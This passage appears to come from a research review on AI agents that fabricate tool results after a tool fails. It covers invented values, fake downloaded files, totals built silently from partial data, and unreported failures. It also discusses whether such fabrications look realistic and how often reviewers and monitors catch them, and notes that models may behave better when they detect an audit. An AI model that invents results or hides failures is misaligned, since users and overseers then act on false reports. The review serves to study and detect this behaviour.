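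Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction that gives the model a way to report failure. Before answering, the model must write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and it must choose FAILED whenever the tool returned no usable value. This cut dishonest answers from 97 (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%), and only one answer got worse. Telling the model to verify the reply, without naming a failure status, helped less. The rate of dishonest answers was 6.54% when the team added that instruction to the original prompt and 4.51% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool. Requiring a status also worked with CrewAI's prompt, though less completely. On subject areas the team had held back for this test, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%.

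The status line also helps a reviewer. When the model declared a failure, the judge rated the rest of its answer honest at least 99.69% of the time. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 45.8–49.1% of cases, so a missing line is a warning sign. But the agent writes the line itself, so the line is not an independent record of what the tool did. Because every question in the benchmark had an unusable result, these figures also can't show how often the instruction would lead a model to declare failure after a tool had worked.

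### A total from half the rows

Some faulty tool replies contain correct but incomplete data. Kaynar and colleagues studied these alongside more obvious faults, using 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In each run, they made a tool fail in one of nine ways and compared the agent's answer with the correct one. Of the 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest rate (5.5%), followed by Llama-3.1-70B (18.7%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (19.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B (25.9%).

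How often agents fabricated results depended heavily on the kind of fault. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and reported the failure honestly in 78.1%. When the tool returned partial data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs and reported a failure in only 22.2%. The true effect of partial data is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, there was nothing to remove or distort, for example because the reply had only one row.

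In one example, an agent had to report a company's total revenue, but a faulty read returned only half of the rows, with no error. The agent added the returned figures correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The actual total was $48,750. The claim "across all rows" was false, and nothing in the tool's reply showed that the rows were complete. A reviewer who repeated the sum from the transcript would also get $32,000.

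Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where an agent accepts faulty data on first contact, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on it. They contrast this with the more familiar explanation that an agent fabricates under pressure after many failed attempts. When a call kept visibly failing and the agent retried it three or more times, 7.0% of runs ended in fabrication. The rate was 20.7% in runs with at most one retry. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

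The comparison by number of retries is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all runs with partial data are in the low-retry group, because an agent has no reason to retry when a reply seems successful. When a tool refused access outright, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how often the agent retried, so retrying itself may do little to prevent fabrication.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it kept the task, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only the text that the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit denial. DeepSeek-V4's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with a denial, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%, so silent ingestion explains a strong agent's fabrications much better than a weak one's. In the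 main experiment, the type of fault accounted for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues correctly conclude that the fault matters more, but both shares are small.

An appeal to honesty should therefore work only when the agent knows something is wrong, and the results fit this. Adding an instruction never to fabricate a value reduced fabrication after denied permission from 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Having the agent write out its reasoning before each action seems to help more, since it gives the agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. When the team removed that step, fabrication on partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

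Sethi and colleagues' low figure for truncated replies, 3.5%, seems at odds with these results. In their benchmark, the reply stops before the one value the agent needs, so the gap is obvious. An agent given half a revenue table can still calculate a total, and that total looks like any other.

### A file in place of the download

An agent can also detect that it has failed to fetch something and then fabricate it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind StableToolBench, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested. Some tasks required the agent to find a document online, save it under a given name and then do further work, often based on its contents. In 40 of these the agent had no download tool, and in another 40 the document did not exist. None of the instructions encouraged the agent to lie.

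GPT-5 judged whether the agent failed to report the problem and whether it wrote a fake file in place of the document. A file did not count as fabricated if the file or the agent's answer gave any hint that the contents were synthetic.

| Model | No download tool: problem unreported | No download tool: fabricated file | No such document: problem unreported | No such document: fabricated file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
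| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 97.5% | 35.0% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 92.5% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 62.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5% | 17.5% | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.0% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.5% | 15.0% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 52.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 32.5% |
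| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 72.0% | 22.3% | 60.7% | 45.0% |

GPT-5 also frequently wrote a file, but its figures are zero because it consistently labelled the file synthetic. Guo, Liu and colleagues think the labelling is probably due to the training against deception that OpenAI describes in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The training evidently didn't cover every case, since GPT-5 still failed to report the missing download tool in 72.5% of those tasks.

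A made-up file is harder to catch than a made-up sentence because someone who looks in the folder finds a document with the right name. The made-up content can then appear in genuine tool output. In some runs, the agent wrote a report, read it back and analyzed it. Similarly, if the help-desk agent failed to download the shop's refund policy, it could write its own, read the file back and quote it to the customer. The tool that read the file would have worked correctly, and the quotation would match its output word for word.

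Agents also passed off other files as the ones they could not open. In 40 tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder. On average, agents used the readable file without saying so in 53.6% of cases. GLM-4.5 did this in 90% of cases and Llama-3.1-405B in 2.5%.

In many of the runs, the agent had clear evidence that it lacked the information, so silent ingestion does not explain these results. One log contains the line "Dose found: None" from a search for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible justification.

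### When an error message is not enough

In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, agents were never dishonest when the tool signalled an error. They conclude that an agent reports a failure honestly if it receives a signal that the tool failed. The other experiments show that this doesn't always hold. Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 15.3% of runs where permission was denied, even though the denial produces an explicit error. The upward-deception benchmark includes 40 tasks with broken file-reading tools, which typically returned an error message. Agents answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of these cases on average, with rates from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2.

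The models differ between the studies, but so do the tasks. Sethi and colleagues asked for one value and accepted any wording, so "the lookup failed" was an easy reply. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, which leaves little room to report a broken tool. Guo, Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the format requirement for three models:

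| Model | Problem unreported, fixed format | Problem unreported, free format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% |

Developers often impose a format to make agents more dependable, but here it made them considerably less honest. This fits with the success of the status line, which gives agents a place in the answer to report a failure. Without an imposed format, agents still hid the problem in about half or more of their answers.

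Direct instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, reducing the rate from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5. Fabricated files were harder to prevent. When the team removed the follow-up work and asked only for the download, the three models reported failure somewhat more often, but they wrote fake files at least as often as before, with Kimi K2's rate rising from 51.3% to 56.3%. Pressure to move on to the next task therefore can't be the main reason that agents make these files.

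### What developers report about newer models

None of these four studies tested a leading model of late 2026. Gurram's 13 models include GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Sethi and colleagues also used for most of their work. The newest model in the upward-deception benchmark is GPT-5. Kaynar and colleagues tested the most recent model, DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest fabrication rate in their experiment, but two of their other three are Llama models from 2024. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often current models fabricate. The circumstances that provoke fabrication may well last longer, because they come partly from tools and harnesses.

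Developers' own reports suggest improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The pre-release audit it describes found the model less likely than its predecessors to "hallucinate inputs, or falsely claim to have completed tasks". *Honesty & Hallucinations* describes an input hallucination as Claude claiming to have a tool that nobody provided or inventing the contents of a missing input. Both behaviors resemble those in the experiments above. But the card's summary gives only the direction of the change, not its size, and it also describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

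According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, gives a rate of 4.6% for a related behavior, dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Despite this large drop, the same card also documents failures in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another outside summary, describes six recurring problems that Anthropic found in 886 of its own staff's sessions with Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. An agent that skips a check and reports its probable result is doing much the same thing as Gurram's agents, although Mythos 5 is a far more capable model.

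OpenAI has classed fabricated tool results as a form of deception since at least December 2025, when its card for GPT-5.2 listed them under that heading, according to stephenvantran.pages.dev's *GPT‑5.2* (2025). OpenAI reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover many kinds of misconduct, so fabrication could have fallen by more than half or hardly at all.

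Audits may also make a model look better than it is if the model recognizes them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by LessWrong user cheema, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, a model Anthropic released on November 9, 2026. In 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic has said little about how this awareness changes the model's behavior. A model that suspects a test may report a broken tool more faithfully than it would for an ordinary user, in which case fabrication would be more common in real use than the audits suggest.

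## Whether an emulator's realism carries over to an agent's fabrications

The second premise is that an agent's fabrications are about as realistic as an emulator's output. Some parts of an agent's situation should make its fabrications less convincing than emulated output, and others should make them more convincing. Nobody appears to have measured the net effect. The evidence supports the claim that fabrications can be as convincing as emulated output, but not that they usually are.

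### The two conditions compared

| | Emulator | Agent that fabricates | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Act as the tool | Complete the user's task | Emulator |
| Documentation | Usually the tool's full documentation | Often only a name, a purpose and the inputs | Emulator |
| Real examples | A few stored replies, or none | Any genuine replies from earlier in the run | Varies |
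| Choice of model | The developer picks one for the job | Whichever model runs the agent | Varies |
| Effort | The reply is the whole task, sometimes with revisions | One pass, on the way to an answer | Emulator |
| Knowledge of the task | The call, and sometimes the history | The whole conversation, including what the user wants | Agent |
| Selection of outputs | Researchers often sample calls to working tools | Fabrications cluster where a tool failed or never ran | Unclear |

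Ahlqvist and colleagues tested their two refinements separately, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Choosing among several drafts barely improved realism, while repeated revision in response to criticism improved it most. In one set of audits, Sonnet 4.6 judged the audit to be the more realistic transcript in 12% of pairs before revision and 35% after eleven rounds. An agent that fabricates tool results gets no such criticism, so the fair comparison is with unrevised emulation.

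Fake tool results can be easy to spot when little effort goes into them. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026), a study of how agents choose between similar tools, used placeholder results in early runs. The stronger models noticed that these were synthetic, and the researchers switched to realistic output.

User complaints are also a biased sample. They cover only the fabrications that somebody noticed, so they would make fabrications look clumsier than they are. Experiments that break a tool on purpose avoid this bias, because the researchers know in advance which results the tool could not have returned.

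### Why a fabrication may be less convincing

The StableToolBench prompt from Guo and colleagues tells the model to imagine that it is an API server and to output only a JSON object. An agent has no such instruction and tends to write as an assistant. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, Claude Opus 4.8 reported "Action taken: replied to Walters" without calling any tool. In another run, it told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named recipients, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. Neither statement looks like the output of an email service. A reviewer who expects a message identifier or a delivery status would notice that it is missing, but someone who reads only the agent's report has no reason to expect one.

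Agents also tend to know less about the tool than an emulator does. Gurram's prompt gave agents each tool's name and description but not its parameters, and they guessed wrong parameter names, such as "duration" for "duration_minutes". When he supplied the parameters, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on ordinary runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Even a complete list of parameters doesn't describe the tool's reply. The tool declarations in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* consist of a name, a purpose and named parameters, so an agent inventing a full reply would have to guess its layout.

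An agent often avoids having to fabricate a complete tool reply by writing only a summary of the supposed result. An emulator study that scores complete replies is therefore weak evidence of how readers would judge a one-sentence claim.

### Why it may be more convincing

An agent that has already used a tool has genuine replies from it in the transcript. These come from the same system on the same day, and they show its layout, naming conventions and usual range of values. *Gecko* has its emulator take earlier replies into account to reduce factual conflicts, and an agent can draw on the same kind of material. The help-desk agent could copy the style of the account lookup when it invents the refund confirmation. An agent that fabricates before any tool has run, as Gurram's agents did, has no earlier replies to copy.

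The agent also has information about what answer would satisfy the user. An emulator given only a refund call has no record that the customer has complained twice and needs the money by Friday, but the agent can fabricate a refund result that fits those details. People tend to question good news less, although a reviewer who sees only successes may eventually become suspicious.

Some fabrications don't involve any invented tool output. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, for example, every row behind the incomplete revenue total was genuine. Emulator studies therefore can't predict how often such answers go undetected. These fabrications may also persist longest as models improve. DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, still did so in 27.2% of the runs where the tool was set to return partial data.

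Other fabrications look right because people can't read the genuine version either. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits, Opus 4.8 made up a PGP block, the string of scrambled characters that encryption software produces, and presented it as an encrypted message. The recipient would discover the problem only when they tried to decrypt it.

### What models can do and what agents usually do

Emulation studies measure what a model can write when asked for realistic output, not what agents write unasked. A few models have been tested both as emulators and for fabrication, and the better emulators did not consistently fabricate more or less often. On successful calls in Guo and colleagues' MirrorAPI test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.27 on a scale of 1 to 10, yet it fabricated more often than any other model in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.10, slightly above GPT-4o, but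 it fabricated in 14.5% of its runs in Gurram's experiment, where GPT-4o never did.

Many fabrications may therefore come from models that are bad at imitating tools. But even a model that can't reproduce a service's full reply can state a believable account balance.

How often fabrications convince people depends on the mix of kinds as well as on their quality:

*P*(pass) = Σ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of fabrications that are of kind *k*, and *p*ₖ is the share of that kind that readers accept. Suppose, for illustration, that readers accept 5% of answers that repeat corrupted text, 80% of invented values and 90% of totals from partial data. If the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, readers accept 68% of all fabrications. If they are 70%, 20% and 10%, readers accept about 29%, even though each kind is just as convincing as before. Emulation studies give a rough idea of *p*ₖ for invented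 tool replies, but not of the shares, which depend on the tools, the harness and the model.

### Three hard cases

A weather service is the easiest tool to imitate. Any large model was trained on many weather reports and can produce a plausible temperature for London in May. An agent can do this without documentation or examples, so the emulator's realism should carry over almost completely for this tool.

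A reviewer who looks up a fabricated temperature may still accept it, because two real weather services can disagree by a degree or two. If daily highs in a given month follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°C, an agent that reports the monthly average will be within 1°C of the day's actual high about 26% of the time and within 3°C about 68% of the time.

A private company database is harder to imitate and, for an outsider, harder to check. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* includes a question about a patient's latest hemoglobin value, which even a very good emulator has no way to determine. But most adults' hemoglobin falls in a fairly narrow range, so a fabricated reading of 13.8 g/dL would look normal for nearly any patient and could conceal severe anemia. A clerk processing the record would not question the reading, though a doctor who had just examined the patient might.

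To fabricate a raw database reply without a genuine example in the transcript, an agent would have to guess the company's field names, status codes and nesting, and an employee who used the system daily might notice a mistake. For this kind of tool, an emulator's realism carries over well when the agent only states a value, but poorly when it invents a full reply without having seen a real one.

A long test log puts the most strain on the premise. Programmers run automated tests to find out whether their code works, and the log lists each test with its result and duration. Here is a short invented one:

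```
test_full_refund       PASSED   0.41s
test_partial_refund    PASSED   0.38s
test_expired_order     PASSED   0.44s
3 passed in 0.97s
```

Each line looks fine, but the three durations add up to 1.23 seconds, which is longer than the stated total and therefore impossible if the tests ran one after another. A longer log has more room for such errors. If each line has an independent 1% chance of containing a noticeable error, a log of 214 lines has only a 12% chance of containing none (0.99²¹⁴ ≈ 0.12). Errors in real fabrications would not be independent, but a longer fabrication is still easier to detect if somebody reads the log.

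An agent can avoid fabricating a test log by writing only "All 214 tests passed in 48.2 seconds." The emulator has to produce the log because the agent it serves is waiting for one, but an agent reporting to a busy programmer can leave it out. Results about emulated logs would therefore underestimate how easily a programmer would accept a fabricated summary. They would also overestimate how easily an agent could produce a convincing log if the programmer asked to see it.

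### Whether results from such different studies can be combined

The two bodies of research may have too little in common to compare, since they use different models, tools and judges, and ask the judges different questions. For example, Llama-3.1-8B came close to the minimum score in the MirrorAPI test, while Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, scored 3.77 out of 5 for tool simulation in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from the models and how much from the tools, judges and scales.

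For the same reason, multiplying figures from different studies would be a mistake. Kaynar and colleagues found fabrication in 17.3% of runs, and an evaluator found 90% of the 2024 emulator's outputs reasonable. The product, 15.6%, does not estimate the share of runs that end in a believable fabrication, because the 90% describes GPT-4-turbo's imitations of online services rather than wrong totals and invented file contents from four other models.

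The best answer is that the argument holds if fabrications pass often enough to matter, whatever the exact rate. Suppose that reviewers accept 90% of emulated replies and that agents fabricate in 5% of 1,000 runs, producing 50 fabrications. If realism carries over fully, 45 of them pass. If reviewers accept fabrications only a quarter as often as emulated replies, about 11 still pass. In either case, a company that relied on plausibility to detect fabrications would have a problem.

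This reply preserves the argument's conclusion, but not the second premise as worded. Nothing so far shows that fabrications are "about as realistic" as emulated output in general. A defensible premise would say that they can be, especially when the tool is familiar, the result is short, or the agent has genuine replies to copy.

### The missing experiment

Testing the stronger version would require genuine, emulated and fabricated results for the same calls, and reviewers who don't know which is which. One workable design has five steps:

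1. Choose calls from real agent runs, including weather lookups, private database queries and test runs, and save the state of the system just before each call.
2. Run each call from that state to get the genuine observation.
3. Give an emulator the documentation and the same call. Use the agent's own model, so that the choice of model can't explain any difference, and add a stronger emulator as a second comparison.
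4. Return to the saved point, make the tool fail, and let the agent continue many times. Keep the results it invents, and never ask it to imitate anything, since that would turn it into an emulator.
5. Show each reviewer one version of each call, mixed and without labels.

The fourth step resembles a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to preview a new model's behavior. They take conversations from an earlier deployment, keep the beginning of each one fixed and generate the next response again. If an agent fabricates at rate *r*, a 95% chance of at least one fabrication takes about ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*) attempts, which is 29 at a rate of 10% and 598 at 0.5%. Studying an agent that rarely fabricates would therefore take many attempts.

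Reviewers should compare items of the same kind. If the agent fabricated only in its final answer, the researchers should have the same agent write one answer from the genuine observation and another from the emulated one, so that reviewers see three answers instead of one answer and two JSON replies. Reviewers should first decide whether to approve the work as they normally would, and learn only afterwards that some results are invented. They should also judge each item separately, because Ahlqvist and colleagues found that some judgments of paired transcripts were circular, with A rated more realistic than B, B than C, and C than A.

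The study would mainly compare how often reviewers accept emulated and fabricated results. Their acceptance rate for genuine results would show how suspicious they were in general. To distinguish acceptance rates of 80% and 70% at a 5% significance level with 80% power, the researchers would need about 290 independent judgments of each version. The 2024 comparison of real and emulated replies had 70 pairs.

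Several studies have done parts of this, and Ahlqvist and colleagues come closest on comparing genuine and emulated output. They compared each recreated coding session with all 50 originals, for a total of 2,500 comparisons per model, as well as with its own original alone. In the 2,500 comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the recreation more realistic 46.9% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 31.3%, Opus 4.7 21.8% and Opus 4.8 14.1%. The researchers cut each transcript before the user's second message, so invented user messages can't explain the gap. However, the emulating model also wrote the system prompt and tool definitions, and the experiment had no human judges of realism and no separate set of spontaneous fabrications.

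Three people read a sample of Gurram's runs, some of which contained spontaneous fabrications. Like the model judge in *Gecko*, they assessed whether the task had succeeded, not whether the output was authentic.

Gurram's released data could shorten the work considerably. His simulated tools, apart from the calendar, always return the same values for the same arguments, and a replay reproduced all 10,396 logged observations that he tested. So for many of the fabricated answers, a researcher could compute what the skipped call would have returned, generate an emulated version and recruit reviewers. But the simulator picks its values at random, so an invented temperature for Mumbai might well look more realistic than the one the tool would have returned.

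## Whether reviewers notice fabricated results

The third premise is that people and models who casually review agents' work apply no stricter test than the judges who found emulated output realistic. This is too strong for errors in general, since reviewers catch many wrong answers, but it is more accurate for invented results. Which errors reviewers catch depends mostly on what facts they have, and a casual reviewer has little beyond the text.

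### What a review has to achieve

Suppose that a share *f* of an agent's results are fabricated, and that a reviewer passes a share *m* of the fabricated results and a share *g* of the genuine ones. Among the results that pass, the fabricated share is

*fm* / (*fm* + (1 − *f*)*g*)

Suppose 5% of results are fabricated (*f*), and a reviewer passes 90% of the fabricated results (*m*) and 95% of the genuine ones (*g*). Of 1,000 results, 50 are fabricated. The reviewer passes 45 of those and about 903 of the 950 genuine ones, stopping five fabrications but also holding back nearly 50 genuine results. The fabricated share falls only from 5% to about 4.7%.

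How much a review reduces the fabricated share depends on *m*/*g*, the pass rate for fabrications divided by the pass rate for genuine results. The ratio is about 0.95 here, and at 1 the review would leave the fabricated share unchanged. Being stricter doesn't help unless it lowers the ratio. A reviewer who passes 45% of fabrications and 47.5% of genuine results rejects more than half of everything, yet 4.7% of the results that pass are still fabricated. Reducing that to 0.5% would require a ratio of about 0.1.

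A realism rate gives at most an estimate of *m*. The 90% for StableToolBench's emulated replies, for example, has no corresponding *g*. Studies of error detection often lack *g* too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, so *m* ranged from 29% to 70%. Litvak did not measure false positives, so even the best system's *m*/*g* is unknown. Together the systems caught 93 errors, but combining them would also combine their false alarms and lower *g*. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. An agent that totals half a table without saying so makes a similar omission.

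### Human readers who lack the true values

Gurram had three annotators label 100 agent runs as correct or incorrect. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.877. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three annotators all agreed on 91 of the 100 runs.

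Gurram then compared their majority verdicts with those of a program that recomputes what the simulated tools should have returned. The program could check 85 of the runs.

| Program's verdict | Annotators accepted the answer | Annotators rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (24 runs) | 19 | 5 |
| Wrong (61 runs) | 13 | 48 |

The annotators and the program agreed on 67 of 85 runs (78.8%). Chance would produce 55.4% agreement, so kappa is only 0.53. Gurram checked the 18 disagreements against the recomputed tool output, which supported the program in 16 and the annotators in none. The other two were ambiguous. In one, the agent had titled an event "All Hands Meeting" instead of "All Hands".

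In eight of the disputes, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. The program treats such answers as wrong, so these eight must be among the 13 wrong answers that the annotators accepted. In four other disputes, the agent correctly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that didn't exist, and the annotators marked the refusal as an error.

The annotators never saw the true values, so these mistakes do not show that they were careless. For each task they had a short description, such as "Event deleted" or "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Someone who expects "Event deleted" will naturally accept an agent that claims to have deleted the event and reject one that reports there was nothing to delete. This kind of review passes more fabrications and fewer honest reports of failure, both of which raise *m*/*g*. The high kappa shows that the annotators applied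 the same standard, though a poor one.

The annotators' judgments were still useful. They accepted 21% of the wrong answers and 79% of the right ones, a ratio of 0.27. If 5% of all answers were wrong, about 1.4% of the accepted ones would be. But the counts don't separate fabrications from other wrong answers, so the annotators' acceptance rate for fabrications is unknown. It may well be higher than 21%, since most of the wrong answers they accepted were fabrications.

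### Automatic readers

Developers often replace human readers with automatic scores, the simplest of which look for matching text. Gurram examined one that accepted an answer if the start of the task description appeared near the start of the answer, or if the answer contained one of the description's first few longer words. This score marked Gemini 2.0 Flash correct in 63.4% of runs, while the trace-based check marked it correct in 5.6% of the same runs. The model had run no tool in 94% of them, but its answers usually named the right city or event, which was enough to pass the text-matching score.

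Language models did better as judges, but their agreement with the human majority ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge and prompt. Changing only the prompt moved a single judge's kappa by 0.23 to 0.39. Gurram wrote the best prompt after inspecting the same sample, so 0.72 is probably optimistic. High agreement with these annotators also may not mean much, because a judge that matched them perfectly would have accepted the same eight invented results.

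Gurram's data also allow a rough comparison of *m* and *g* for automatic readers. He ran each task once normally and once with a corrupted argument. The table shows how often each reader accepted answers from the normal runs, for two groups of tasks. In the first group, the agent ran no tools either time. In the second, the calls in the corrupted run ran without errors, and most of the normal runs used the right tools too.

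| Reader | No tool ran (351 answers) | Tools mostly ran (376 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | 68.7% accepted | 63.3% accepted |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Majority of three model judges | 39.3% | 19.9% |
| Trace-based check | 0.0% | 73.7% |

All three readers that relied on task descriptions accepted answers more often when no tool had run than when one had. The majority vote of three judges accepted them about twice as often. If 5% of answers were fabricated before review (*f* = 5%), such a review would raise the fabricated share among accepted answers to about 9.4%, which is worse than having no review.

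That figure is not typical of model judges. The two groups differ in their tasks and mix of models, and some answers in the first group were refusals or placeholders that fabricated nothing. The judges also worked from misleading descriptions. But the comparison shows that a reviewer can systematically favor invented results, because an agent that makes up its answer can always give the one the task seems to call for, while real tools sometimes return something less convenient.

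The same judges also missed most of the added errors when an agent received real data about the wrong thing. Corrupting one argument, for example by swapping London for Manchester, raised the true error rate by 22.0 percentage points, but the error rate measured by the three-judge majority rose by only 2.5 points.

In an early version of their monitor, Kaynar and colleagues had a second model decide whether the agent's final answer was fabricated and let it veto the answer. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The other 33 were presumably of honest reports of failure.

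A team that relied on the early monitor's vetoes would have lost almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. The monitor still probably did better than chance, because correct answers were much more common. In the main experiment, 45.6% of answers were correct and 17.3% were fabricated. If the early monitor saw a similar mix, it vetoed wrong answers at about three times the rate of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues blame the monitor's errors on its question, which asked the model to judge whether answers were correct when it had no way to check.

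Their grading results support this explanation. When two Claude models sorted 216 runs by the agent's behavior, with labels such as "retry loop" and "fabrication", agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.58. It rose to 0.91 when the same models compared each final answer with the correct one. The second task also had fewer categories, which makes agreement easier, but access to the correct answer probably explains much of the improvement.

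### Locating the faulty step

A reviewer who reads the whole transcript has more evidence than one who sees only the answer. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models use that extra evidence. Their benchmark has 693 transcripts, 443 of which contain a hallucination that led to a wrong answer. Each model reads the user's question and the transcript, decides whether the agent hallucinated, and if so names the first step responsible.

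Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, naming the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, and guessing would get 7.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 19.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14.6%, while GPT-5 scored 4.9%, worse than guessing.

These results are only indirect evidence about invented tool output. The tool-use category covers calls that the agent omitted, made with wrong arguments, made unnecessarily, or made in conflict with one another. Omitted calls are the closest to invented output, since they can lead to unsupported answers. The benchmark is also deliberately difficult, because Liu and colleagues removed every transcript on which four model judges fully agreed. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

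GPT-5 located the faulty step in 40.3% of transcripts with up to five steps, but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing it the transcript one step at a time raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, but this used more than three times as many tokens, and a person in a hurry is unlikely to read this way.

The human annotators had the correct answers and worked solutions, which can reveal an error without showing where it occurred. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed in 98.9% of cases on whether a run contained a hallucination, but in only 77.9% on which step caused it.

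*Beyond Final Answers* compared a model judge with human reviewers who read the transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts. Over 224 industrial runs, agreement between the judge and the humans was moderate (kappa 0.456). The judge passed 12 of the 153 runs in which the humans found a hallucination (8%) and 35 of the 71 they considered clean (49%). The ratio of these pass rates is 0.16, much better than in Gurram's data. If 5% of runs were fabricated, a judge with this ratio would reduce the share to about 0.8% among the runs it passed. But the judge had the expected answer, which a casual reviewer lacks, and it still flagged about half of the runs the humans considered clean.

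The judge's success also depended heavily on the type of error. It correctly labelled 78 of 95 procedural hallucinations, where the agent skipped a required step or claimed to have completed one that never happened. It correctly labelled only 3 of 17 referential hallucinations, where the agent relied on an observation or an earlier result that did not exist. The judge did flag 13 of those 17 runs for one reason or another, so someone checking those flags might have found the missing observation, but it passed the other four.

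One transcript shows how easy such an error can be to miss. A user asked whether there were anomalies in the water flow of a cooling unit called Chiller 6. The anomaly-detection tool returned an empty observation, but the agent that wrote the final answer reported that it had detected anomalies. Someone who read only that answer would have no reason to doubt it. The error is visible in the transcript, but only because the observation is blank.

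Unclear reasoning in a transcript may sometimes help reviewers notice hallucinations. In the same dataset, agents hallucinated in 94.3% of the runs that the evaluation framework marked as lacking clear and justified reasoning, but in only 9.1% of the runs it marked as clear. However, the study's definition of hallucination includes skipped steps and broken logic, which also make reasoning unclear, so the correlation is less informative about a single invented value in an otherwise orderly run.

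The human reviewers in this study spent 8 to 12 minutes on each transcript, reading more carefully than people who review agents' work in passing. At ten minutes each, two hundred transcripts would take one reviewer about 33 hours.

### Whether expertise or suspicion helps

Trials of scientific peer review give some reason to doubt that experts, or readers who expect to be deceived, would do better than these annotators and judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes two trials in which qualified reviewers read papers that contained major errors. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In the other, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training packages helped only modestly.

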